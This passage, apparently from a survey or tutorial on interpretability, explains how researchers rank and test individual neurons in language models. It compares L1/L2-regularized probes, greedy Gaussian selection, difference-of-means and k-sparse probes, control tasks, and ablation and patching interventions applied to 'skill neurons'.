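When neurons have identical activations, every way of splitting a given positive weight into nonnegative parts among them has the same L1 penalty, so the split a probe learns depends on details of the fitting procedure. The L2 penalty is smallest only when the weight is split equally.

Now let B's activation always be 99% of A's. To keep the same predictions, the weights must satisfy $w_A + 0.99\,w_B = 2$. Under L1, the penalty is 2 with all the weight on A and 2.02 with all of it on B, so A gets all the weight. Under L2, the penalty is smallest when the weights are about 1.01 for A and 1.00 for B. If B's activations were 1% larger than A's instead, L1 would put all the weight on B, while the L2 weights would hardly change.

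Rescaling the two neurons to equal variance would restore the tie, but in real data small random differences would then decide which one L1 keeps. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes this choice as highly unstable because small changes in the training data lead to different selections.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved a general version for linear regression. With both penalties present, two standardized predictors with correlation $\rho$ and weights of the same sign satisfy

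$$|w_i - w_j| \le \frac{\lVert y \rVert_1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute target values. As the correlation approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero and the weights must become equal. Without the L2 term there is no such guarantee. The elastic net is their name for the combination of penalties, which Dalvi and colleagues adopted to find both single neurons and correlated groups.

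A weight of zero under L1 is therefore weak evidence that a neuron lacks the information. Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron with an L1 penalty, which could have given zero weight to other neurons with much the same information. That may be why a classifier retrained without the sentiment neuron did almost as well.

L2 regularization has a different bias, which is to rank duplicated neurons too low. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) explain in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* that $k$ identical predictors each get $1/k$ of the weight that one would get alone. If ten copies of an excellent neuron shared a weight of 2, each would get 0.2 and rank below a mediocre neuron with a weight of 0.5 and no copies.

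### Greedy selection under a Gaussian model

Researchers can rank neurons without using a probe's weights by measuring how well groups of neurons predict the label. A greedy search picks the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the prediction. An ordinary probe needs a separate training run for each candidate group, so picking 50 of the 768 dimensions in BERT, a masked language model like RoBERTa, would take more than 37,000 runs.

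Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reduce this to a single fit. They model the activations $h$ of words with label $v$ as a multivariate Gaussian with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, and obtain label probabilities from Bayes' rule:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

To get the model for a subset $C$ of neurons, one keeps only the entries of $\mu_v$ and the rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$ that belong to $C$. The search then adds the neuron $j$ that maximizes the log-probability of the correct labels on held-out data:

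$$j^* = \arg\max_{j \notin C} \sum_n \log p\big(v^{(n)} \mid h^{(n)}_{C \cup \{j\}}\big)$$

They applied this to grammatical properties such as tense and number in 36 languages. In multilingual BERT, two dimensions largely separated English present from past tense, and 35 dimensions were enough on average to capture a reasonable amount of the information about a property.

Like L1, the greedy method ranks duplicates low, because a near-copy of a neuron already in the group adds almost no information. It can also miss two neurons that are informative only together, because neither helps when added on its own. The Gaussian assumption is probably a poor fit for feed-forward neurons, since ReLU sets many of their activations to exactly zero. A joint model of all the neurons in RoBERTa-base would also need about 680 million covariance values per label.

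In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) keep the greedy search but drop the Gaussian assumption. They train one linear probe while repeatedly drawing subsets of neurons and zeroing the rest, so that its weights work reasonably well for any subset. This addresses the problem in the zeroing test above, where the probe had been trained only on the full set. On 29 grammatical properties in six languages, the new probe generally extracted more information about the label from a given subset than either the Gaussian probe or an ordinary linear one.

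### The difference of class means

Antverg and Belinkov also proposed a ranking that needs no trained classifier, which they called Probeless. If $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s mean activation over words with label $z$, its score is

$$r_j = \sum_{z, z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

With two labels, this ranks neurons by the distance between each neuron's two means. Like predictivity, it scores each neuron separately, so copies of a good neuron rank next to each other. In the opening example, neuron B would score zero because its mean is the same for both labels.

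The formula ignores how much a neuron varies within each label. A neuron with means of 10 and 11 for the two labels and a standard deviation of 5 scores twice as high as one with means of 0 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, although only the second separates the labels well. Dividing by the spread within labels would correct this, as the F-statistic does by dividing the variance between labels by the variance within them.

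### k-sparse probes

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limit the probe to at most $k$ non-zero weights. They select $k$ neurons, train a fresh logistic regression on those alone and measure its accuracy on new data. With $k = 1$, the probe is much like predictivity, except that the threshold on the single neuron is fitted. Raising $k$ shows how many neurons the prediction needs.

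"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features, such as whether a text is in French. The table gives average F1 scores at the best layer. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a probe's positive guesses that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

| How the neurons were selected | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=8$ | Time |
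|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Weights of an L1-penalized probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Search for the provably best group | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

With a single neuron, ranking by difference of means did as well as any other method and took a fraction of a second. With eight neurons, the L1 ranking did slightly better, probably because the neurons with the largest mean differences partly duplicate one another. The F-statistic gave almost the same scores as the difference of means, so differences in scale seem to have mattered little here.

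However, the comparison is biased against methods that choose neurons jointly. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences, and to 50 for the exact search, which also had a one-minute time limit. A neuron like B, which is useful only in combination, would probably have been removed before any joint method was applied.

Some information has to be read from several neurons together. In Pythia-1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they tested. They interpret this as superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

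A jump in accuracy between $k=1$ and $k=3$ is not enough to establish superposition. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons because separate neurons track being alive, being female and playing soccer.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer already in the activations. This may have happened in the part-of-speech results above, because a probe can mostly infer a word's part of speech from which word it is. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe learns the task itself.

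For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags drawn more often. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag, whatever the context. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

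$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe on the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorizing, and even the linear probe memorized a good deal.

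A probe on fewer neurons has fewer weights to memorize with. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, a part-of-speech probe on all 9,984 dimensions of BERT's layers had an accuracy of 96.0% and a selectivity of 14.5. A probe retrained on the top 400 had an accuracy of 95.9% and a selectivity of 31.7. The accuracy is good evidence that 400 neurons are enough. The rise in selectivity is weaker evidence that these neurons were well chosen, since a probe on any 400 would have fewer weights.

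Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random tag removes the ambiguity of real language and may produce a fairly trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialized model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity may penalize activations that make words easy to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning them. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline for probes.

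Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't transfer directly to tasks like film-review sentiment, because they rely on the same words occurring in the training and test data. Reviews rarely recur, so a probe that had memorized random labels for every training review would still be at chance on new ones, and its control accuracy wouldn't measure its capacity.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

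Researchers commonly evaluate a ranking by giving its top neurons to the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov point out that high accuracy can then come from well-chosen neurons or from a good probe. To separate the two, they paired every ranking with every probe.

They took word representations from three layers of multilingual BERT and predicted grammatical attributes such as gender and tense in nine languages. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer. They compared seven rankings: the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, each in normal and reversed order, and a random order. For each ranking, they trained both a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top $k$ neurons, for $k$ up to 150.

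In almost half of the configurations, the results were as one would hope. Every normal ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed ranking, whichever classifier used them. The rest fell into two groups:

- In one group, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier did with its own best ones, once $k$ was large enough.
- In the other, the linear classifier did better with random or reversed neurons than the Gaussian classifier did with its own best ones.

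The winning method did better because of its classifier, so comparing only the two complete methods would have wrongly suggested that it found better neurons. Memorization explains much of the first group. In every configuration, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one beyond a certain $k$, and this group included most part-of-speech configurations, where memorizing common function words helps a lot. In the second group, few or none of the informative dimensions had a Gaussian distribution, and the Gaussian classifier's accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

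For a given classifier, a normal ranking was usually better than a random one, and a random one was usually better than a reversed one. Across all configurations, these differences were statistically significant. Holding the classifier fixed also allows a fair comparison of the ranking methods. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, and better with its own when it used many. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both, although it did best in most of the experiments that measured effects on the model's own output.

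Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found a similar problem when they used a plain linear classifier to evaluate neuron rankings on part-of-speech tasks in BERT. With 30 neurons, the L2 ranking reached 95% accuracy, L1 93%, Probeless 92% and a random selection 81%. With 100 neurons, the random selection reached 92%, only six points below the best ranking. The classifier is itself a linear probe, so it may favour the L1 and L2 rankings, and with enough neurons its accuracy barely differs between a good selection and an arbitrary one.

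One proposed way to evaluate ranking methods is to score each by how much its top neurons overlap with those of the others, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Probeless had the highest average overlap at 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the Gaussian method and 0.02 for random selection. The methods agree more than chance would predict, but agreement can also come from a shared bias. Probeless and linear probes both rank neurons highly when their mean activations differ between labels, while a greedy search skips neurons that duplicate ones already chosen, which Probeless includes. A method may therefore have low overlap because it selects for something different, not because its ranking is worse.

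### Choosing between a single-neuron score and a joint probe

Scoring each neuron separately is the better way to list candidates to switch off. It keeps duplicates, whereas an L1 or greedy ranking may list only one copy of a signal. Switching off only the listed neurons might then change nothing, even if the model depends on the signal. Single-neuron scores also need little computation and have no weights that could memorize the training data. Their main drawback is that the top 100 neurons may all carry the same signal.

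A joint probe is more useful when no single neuron predicts the label well, or when the goal is to find out how many neurons the information is spread over. On the tweet task of Wang and colleagues, for example, gradually raising $k$ would show whether a few more neurons close the 14-point gap to the full model. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true from false factual statements, sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy reached 90% only with about 1,024 neurons. They suspect that even this probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

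Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast single-neuron score to find promising neurons and layers, then running an exact search among those. They warn that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the data. To find these, researchers can remove the selected neurons, refit the probe on the rest, and repeat until its accuracy drops.

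## Checking what a high score reflects

The best SST-2 neuron matches the labels 91.6% of the time, far more often than chance, but the reason isn't clear from the score. Prompt tuning may have created the match. The neuron may also track the word the model is about to output, a few telltale words in the review, or some general property of text that helps with many tasks. Wang and colleagues checked all four explanations without changing any activations.

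### Untrained models and untuned prompts

Wang and colleagues scored the neurons again with untuned prompts, either random vectors or words written by hand, to see what tuning contributes. They also used random prompts to score the neurons of an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. Like a control task for a probe, this shows how high the scores go when the model has learned nothing. The table gives the accuracy of the top neurons in percent. Chance is 33.3% for Tweet and MNLI and 50% for the other tasks.

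| Task | Untrained model, random prompt | Pretrained, random prompt | Pretrained, hand-written prompt | Pretrained, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

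On SST-2, random prompts give 52.8% in the untrained model and 78.1% in the pretrained one. Both models get the same kind of prompt, so the gap must come from pretraining.

Tuning helps much more on some tasks than on others. On the two topic tasks, the neurons do almost as well without it. On SST-2, a random prompt gives about two thirds of the tuned neuron's margin over chance, but on MNLI it gives only about a sixth. On Tweet, the pretrained model with a random prompt does no better than the untrained model, and both score about the same as always answering "neutral". This check therefore gives little evidence for MNLI, and none for Tweet, that the neurons were predictive before tuning.

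The best neuron may also differ between random and tuned prompts. Comparing the top 100 neurons under each would show whether tuning improves neurons that were already predictive or makes other neurons predictive.

An untrained model can score 62.7% on AG News because even a random network gives each word its own vector, and some of that information survives the random layers. A neuron's activation therefore depends on which words occur, and articles about business and sports use different words. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports a similar result for grammatical properties. Probes on two untrained models clearly beat guessing the most common label, mostly by relying on word identity, but did far worse than probes on the trained models.

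Beating random guessing is therefore weak evidence of anything learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing against many untrained copies of the model instead. If $b$ of $B$ copies score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

The paper applies this test to linear probes for sentiment, using 1,000 IMDB sentences and 100 untrained copies of BERT. At every layer, the probe on the pretrained model did much better than guessing but was not statistically distinguishable from the probes on the untrained copies.

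This is consistent with the IMDB result in the table. A probe on all 768 dimensions can combine word information scattered across an untrained network, which raises the baseline, but a single neuron can't. The best neuron scored 58.0% in the untrained model and 76.7% in the pretrained one. Wang and colleagues ran only five trials, so the smallest p-value this test could give is 1/6. But the gap is almost 19 points, and the standard deviation across trials was only 0.7 points for the untrained model and 2.0 for the pretrained one, so more trials probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

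### Do random prompts prove an origin in pretraining?

The results with random prompts show that pretraining produces some predictive neurons. Wang and colleagues never tuned a prompt for the untrained model, so their results don't show that pretraining produced everything found with a tuned prompt. A soft prompt is the same for every review, so it can't contain any review's label, but tuning might make its tokens respond to words associated with positive labels, even in a random network.

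Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran this kind of control on factual questions, such as where a person was born. They tuned soft prompts on an untrained BERT, which could not know any facts, and still got some correct answers. Most came from prompts that made the model always give the most common answer. A neuron couldn't score well this way on balanced data, because predictivity depends on differences between inputs. However, some correct answers seemed to come from the many links in the training data between words in the question and the answer. For example, an organization with "football" in its name is likely to be a member of FIFA.

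A sentiment task might give a tuned prompt even more information to use, since the review itself contains the evidence for the label. It is unknown how much of the 91.6% on SST-2 a tuned prompt could produce in an untrained model. Testing this would take little compute.

Leaving out tuning avoids the problem. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, scored neurons in T5 and in Switch Transformer, a model whose feed-forward layers consist of separate groups of neurons called experts. They took each neuron's highest activation over the input and scored it by average precision, using hand-written input templates for the classification tasks. Their 576 binary tests covered word senses, factual relations and classification tasks such as SST-2. In each layer, the best neurons of the pretrained models scored much higher than those of untrained ones.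 Switch Transformer's pretraining data did not include the classification tasks, so the model cannot have learned them from labelled examples.

Zhang and colleagues also pretrained both models from scratch and ranked the neurons at successive checkpoints. The rankings changed less and less from one checkpoint to the next and had largely settled after about 75% of the training steps. This fits the idea that neurons acquire their roles during pretraining, although the rankings would also settle if training changed the weights less towards the end.

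Together, these results are good evidence that pretraining creates neurons that predict task labels, but they don't establish how much of a particular neuron's score under a tuned prompt comes from pretraining. Wang and colleagues' other argument about the neurons' origin relies on an intervention, disturbing the same neurons in models adapted by other methods.

### Random label words

A neuron could predict the labels just because it helps produce one of the label words, "Positive" or "Negative". To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with random words from RoBERTa's vocabulary, tuned new prompts and ranked the neurons again. If the top neurons had scored well only because they helped produce the original words, the rankings should have changed a lot.

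They compared the rankings from five sets of random words using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of neurons. The average over all tasks was 0.87, so the rankings as a whole depend little on the label words.

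The correlation is weaker evidence about the skill neurons, because they are a tiny part of the ranking. Suppose the top 100 of a layer's 3,072 neurons swapped places with 100 neurons from the middle. Each of these 200 neurons would move by about 1,486 ranks, and the correlation would still be 0.91. So the correlation could be 0.87 even if the top 100 neurons changed completely. Such a change is unlikely in practice, because most neurons score close to 50% and small random differences decide their order, while the top neurons stand out more clearly. Still, the overlap between the top 100 neurons under different label words would be more informative.

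### Lists of associated words

Earlier work had found neurons that respond to particular words. A skill neuron that only responded to words like "wonderful" would predict sentiment fairly well without working out what the sentence as a whole expresses. To check for this, Wang and colleagues ranked words in two ways for each task's top neuron. They ranked them by how closely the direction of each word's input vector matches that of the neuron's weights, and by the neuron's average activation for each word. They read the top and bottom ten words in each ranking.

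They conclude that the words for the SST-2 neuron do not convey sentiment. That is mostly true of the top words, which include "village" and "starters". But the bottom of the first list includes "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", and the bottom of the second includes "repression", "illegal" and "abusers". If this neuron, like the one in their opening example, is less active for negative reviews, these lists could come from a neuron that detects negative words. The IMDB neuron's words also have a theme, with "goodbye", "farewell" and "concludes" among those with the lowest average activation. The DBpedia neuron's words have no apparent theme.

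Even if the lists had no theme, the neuron could still be responding to keywords. Comparing weights with input vectors makes most sense in the lowest layers, where a token's vector is still close to its input vector. Ackermann and Ohmer found that highly predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers, where attention and earlier neurons have changed the vectors considerably. The average activation could miss keywords for a different reason. The neuron's predictivity comes from the soft-prompt tokens, and attention could bring information about negative words to those tokens. The neuron could then respond to that information there without responding to the words themselves.

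A better test would use reviews whose keywords suggest the opposite of the reviewer's opinion, such as "there isn't a dull moment". A neuron that tracks the opinion should respond to this as it does to other positive reviews, while one that tracks negative words should not.

### Rankings for similar and different tasks

A neuron might also predict sentiment because it tracks something general, such as parts of speech, that helps with many tasks. In that case it should rank highly for unrelated tasks too. Wang and colleagues computed the rank correlation between neurons' predictivities for every pair of tasks in each of the 12 layers, then averaged over the layers. The correlations were clearly higher between tasks of the same type, such as two sentiment tasks, than between tasks of different types. This difference grew from the lower to the upper layers, which fits earlier findings that lower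 layers hold more general information.

The label words can't explain this pattern. All the binary tasks used "Positive" and "Negative" as labels, even the task of telling companies from athletes, so a neuron tied to one of those words would have made the rankings more alike across all tasks.

Similar subject matter is a more serious rival explanation. SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews, and Wang and colleagues chose the AG News and DBpedia labels to be alike. Shared vocabulary could make the rankings similar even if no neuron represented a skill. Ackermann and Ohmer repeated the analysis and included two paraphrase tasks from different sources, Quora questions and sentences from news articles, which helps test this explanation. In both RoBERTa and T5, the correlations were again high between tasks of the same type and low between tasks of different types.

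The correlations were higher overall in T5. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest this is because many T5 neurons are inactive on almost every input, so they rank at the bottom for every task. If half the neurons never activate and tie for last place on two tasks, and the other half have unrelated rankings, the overall correlation is still 0.86. A high correlation between two tasks therefore means little unless it is higher than for other pairs of tasks in the same model. When Ackermann and Ohmer rescaled the correlations within each model, the difference between similar and dissimilar tasks remained.

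Ackermann and Ohmer also compared the neuron rankings for each dataset with those for its adversarial version, in which small alterations leave the meaning intact. If the rankings reflected a general skill, they should have stayed similar. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.84 in T5, but between −0.01 and 0.07 in RoBERTa. Noise may explain part of the low correlations in RoBERTa, because the adversarial datasets are small. The alterations were also designed to fool models like RoBERTa. Even so, the results are evidence against treating RoBERTa's SST-2 ranking as a ranking for sentiment in general. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that some neurons that predict the adversarial labels well may not be skill neurons at all.

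Some neurons apparently score high on more than one type of task. Zhang and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons for each of their tests and measured how much the lists overlapped. In untrained models the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance. In pretrained models it was highest between tests of the same type, but the lists for factual relations and classification tasks also overlapped more than in untrained models.

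### Replacing the label with another quantity

These checks start from a neuron that predicts the label and look for other things its activation might track. Zhao and colleagues instead start from another quantity and look for neurons whose activations correlate with it. They trained 20-token soft prompts for an instruction-tuned Qwen 1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters and ran three experiments.

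The first used an adaptation of Skill-Mix, a test in which language models write text that requires particular skills. GPT-4 wrote question–answer pairs that required either spatial reasoning or creating a metaphor, and the quantity was which skill a pair required. The ten best neurons all had absolute correlations of at least 0.83, and the best one's activations differed clearly between the two groups.

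This is limited evidence that the neuron helps with spatial reasoning. Spatial questions contain words like "right", "box" and "table", so a neuron that responds to such vocabulary would also separate the groups. The soft prompt comes after the question but before the answer, so the activation can depend on the question but not on the answer. The activation may show that the model distinguishes two kinds of request, but it doesn't show that the neuron helps with the reasoning.

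The second experiment used HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut, lexical overlap, is to assume that a sentence follows if all its words occur in the other. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the judge was thanked by the lawyer", although it contains no new words. Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons that separate the lexical-overlap pairs from pairs designed around other shortcuts.

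The correlations were much lower here: the threshold for the top ten was 0.43, and a neuron at that threshold accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the category. The best neuron's activations differed between all three shortcut categories, including the two that Zhao and colleagues had not targeted in the search. But the categories describe how the dataset's creators constructed the pairs, so a neuron could recognize the sentence structure of lexical-overlap pairs even in a model that never takes the shortcut. Correlating activations with the model's errors on pairs where the shortcut fails would test more directly whether a neuron's activity is related to the model's use of the shortcut.

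### A neuron that follows a shortcut

Zhao and colleagues found their strongest correlations in the arithmetic experiment, which compared neuron activity with the model's loss. The top-ten threshold was a correlation of 0.93. The ten questions on which the selected neuron was least active were all multiplications that could be solved from the last digit alone. One was 56,510 times 52,373, whose product must end in 0 because 0 times 3 is 0. Only one option, 2,959,598,230, ended in 0.

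The ten questions suggest that the neuron follows a feature of the answer options rather than multiplication. Its high correlation with success alone might have led someone to call it a multiplication neuron. Any skill neuron could be mislabeled this way, because a score only measures how well the activation matches the chosen label or quantity. If a shortcut gives the right answer on most examples in a dataset, a neuron that follows the shortcut and one that follows the intended skill will get similar scores.

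Reading extreme examples is a good way to come up with such explanations but a poor way to confirm them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons (dimensions of BERT's final representation). Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of cases, but the pattern often depended on the dataset. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects. Random directions, which combine many neurons arbitrarily, produced patterns about as often (82%), while randomly drawn sentences did so in 14% of cases.

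Beyond the ten questions, Zhao and colleagues also plotted the neuron's activations for questions with and without the shortcut and found a clear difference between the two groups. But if the group without the shortcut includes additions and other operations, the difference might partly reflect whether a question involves multiplication. Comparing only multiplication questions would rule this out.

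The size of the answer is another possible explanation. For the example above, the paper prints two of the wrong options, 16,619,555 and 204,563,610,029. A rough estimate of 3 billion is enough to reject both. If wrong options are often far from the right size, the neuron might track how easily an estimate gives the answer, and the last digit might matter less than it seems.

Testing the model with two new sets of answer options could separate these explanations. All the options in one set would end in the same digit but differ greatly in size, while those in the other would be close in size but end in different digits. If the model relies on last digits, its accuracy should fall on the first set and stay about the same on the second, and the neuron's activation should change accordingly. This test would show which feature the neuron's activation tracks and whether the model's answers depend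 on that feature, but not whether they depend on the neuron. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as correlational and leave causality to future work.

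## Intervening on neurons to test whether the model uses them

What an intervention reveals about a neuron depends on how it changes the neuron's activation. An invented network with four neurons makes this easy to see. It computes a score

$$z = 2B + 2C - D + 0 \cdot A + 0.5$$

and answers "positive" if $z > 0$ and "negative" otherwise. Half of the inputs are positive (label 1) and half are negative (label 0). The activations of A, B and C always equal the label, and D's activation is always 1. The score is therefore 3.5 for positive inputs and −0.5 for negative ones, and the network is always right.

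A, B and C each have a predictivity of 100%. D never exceeds its own mean, so its predictivity is 50%, the lowest possible. Ranking neurons by predictivity can't distinguish A from B and C, even though A has a weight of zero and so doesn't affect the network's output.

Setting activations to zero only partly separates them. Zeroing A changes nothing. Zeroing B or C alone lowers the score of positive inputs from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still above zero, so every answer stays correct. Zeroing B and C together gives every input a score of −0.5, and accuracy falls to 50%. The network uses both neurons but needs only one of them to answer correctly.

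D behaves in the opposite way. It is constant, so it carries no information about the label, but zeroing it raises the score of negative inputs to 0.5. The network then outputs "positive" every time, and accuracy falls to 50%. Fixing D at its mean changes nothing, because D already has that value.

### Kinds of intervention

Zero ablation and mean ablation are the two simplest ways to remove a neuron's signal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Resample ablation instead gives the neuron the activation it had on another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for removed parts, calls this probably the most principled choice because every inserted value occurs naturally.

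The table gives the invented network's accuracy under each intervention. The accuracy for resampling is an average over many random draws of the other input.

| Neurons changed | Predictivity | Zeroed | Fixed at mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B alone, or C alone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| B and C | – | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

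Mean ablation makes B look indispensable, though not D. B's mean is 0.5, which adds 1 to every score and raises the scores of negative inputs from −0.5 to 0.5. The network gets these inputs wrong because the inserted value is misleading evidence for "positive", not because it needs B's information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this effect spoofing and addresses it by searching for the constant that reduces performance least. Replacing B with any constant between −0.7 and 0.2 leaves all the answers correct, so the whole drop in accuracy under mean ablation comes from spoofing.

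In real networks, too, fixing activations at their means can do more damage than zeroing them. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly more damage in image classifiers. A result is more convincing if it holds under both interventions.

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one chosen input to another, allows more precise tests. In a positive input, giving B the value it has for a negative one lowers the score to 1.5, but the answer stays "positive", so B is not necessary for that answer. In a negative input, giving B the value it has for a positive one raises the score from −0.5 to 1.5 and flips the answer, so B is sufficient to produce "positive". Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either input is enough. In an AND gate, corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does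 not bring it back.

Researchers can also add random noise to an activation, multiply it by a factor, or shift it towards its typical value for another label.

### Setting up the test

A test of skill neurons involves five choices:

1. **The intervention.** Ablation tests whether the model needs the neuron's signal. Noise tests whether the output is sensitive to the neuron, which is a different question.
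2. **Its strength.** Too little noise changes nothing, and too much damages any model. Several strengths give a curve instead of a single point.
3. **The token positions.** Intervening only at the soft-prompt tokens tests the signal that was scored, although in the last layer this cannot affect the answer. Intervening everywhere also disrupts whatever the neuron does at the mask and at the words.
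4. **The number of neurons.** Since neurons may substitute for one another, researchers usually disturb growing groups, starting from the top of the ranking.
5. **The random control.** The same intervention on equally many random neurons, ideally from the same layers, gives the damage to expect from disturbing any group of that size.

Testing whether a model uses a set of neurons requires measuring how the intervention changes the model's own answers. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) fixed 53 to 92 selected neurons at their means and measured the accuracy of a separate linear probe, which fell by at most 0.11 points. This result shows how much the probe relies on those neurons, but not how much BERT does.

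With these choices made, a researcher can test for three properties.

**Necessity** means that the model does worse without the selected neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure it against a random control:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{random ablated}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{selected ablated}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If a model scores 90% intact, 86% without a random group and 50% without the selected one, the necessity is 36/90, or 0.4.

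**Sufficiency** means that the model still does well on the task when the neurons outside the selected group are ablated. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, also require that ablating the selected neurons along with the others seriously harms performance. If it doesn't, the model never needed that part of the network for the task, and almost any small group would pass the test.

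**Specificity** means that removing a group of neurons harms the task they were selected for more than removing other tasks' groups does. To measure this, Li and Subramani ablate a task's own group, record the loss in accuracy on that task, and subtract the average loss when they ablate the groups for other tasks. If ablating the sentiment neurons lowers accuracy on a sentiment task by 40 points, and ablating the groups for five other tasks lowers it by 10 points on average, the gap is 30 points.

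Parts of a model are often necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five language models, and chose which parts to ablate by their estimated effect on the output. Most groups of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks were necessary for their task, but the specificity gap averaged only 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on the method of estimation, so ablating another task's group did nearly as much harm. For groups of single feed-forward neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Li and Subramani ablated parts by setting their activations to zero, and the conclusions held when they used mean activations instead. So groups of neurons can be specific to a task, but neurons chosen because they predict a task's labels need their own test.

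### Adding noise to the skill neurons

Wang and colleagues tested necessity and specificity by adding noise to neurons' activations. They drew the noise for each activation from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. They disturbed neurons in order from most to least predictive and recorded the prompt-tuned model's accuracy as the share of disturbed neurons grew. As a control, they disturbed neurons in random order.

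On Tweet, perturbing neurons in order of predictivity reduced accuracy much more than perturbing them in random order, and the other six tasks gave similar results. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons are crucial for handling tasks.

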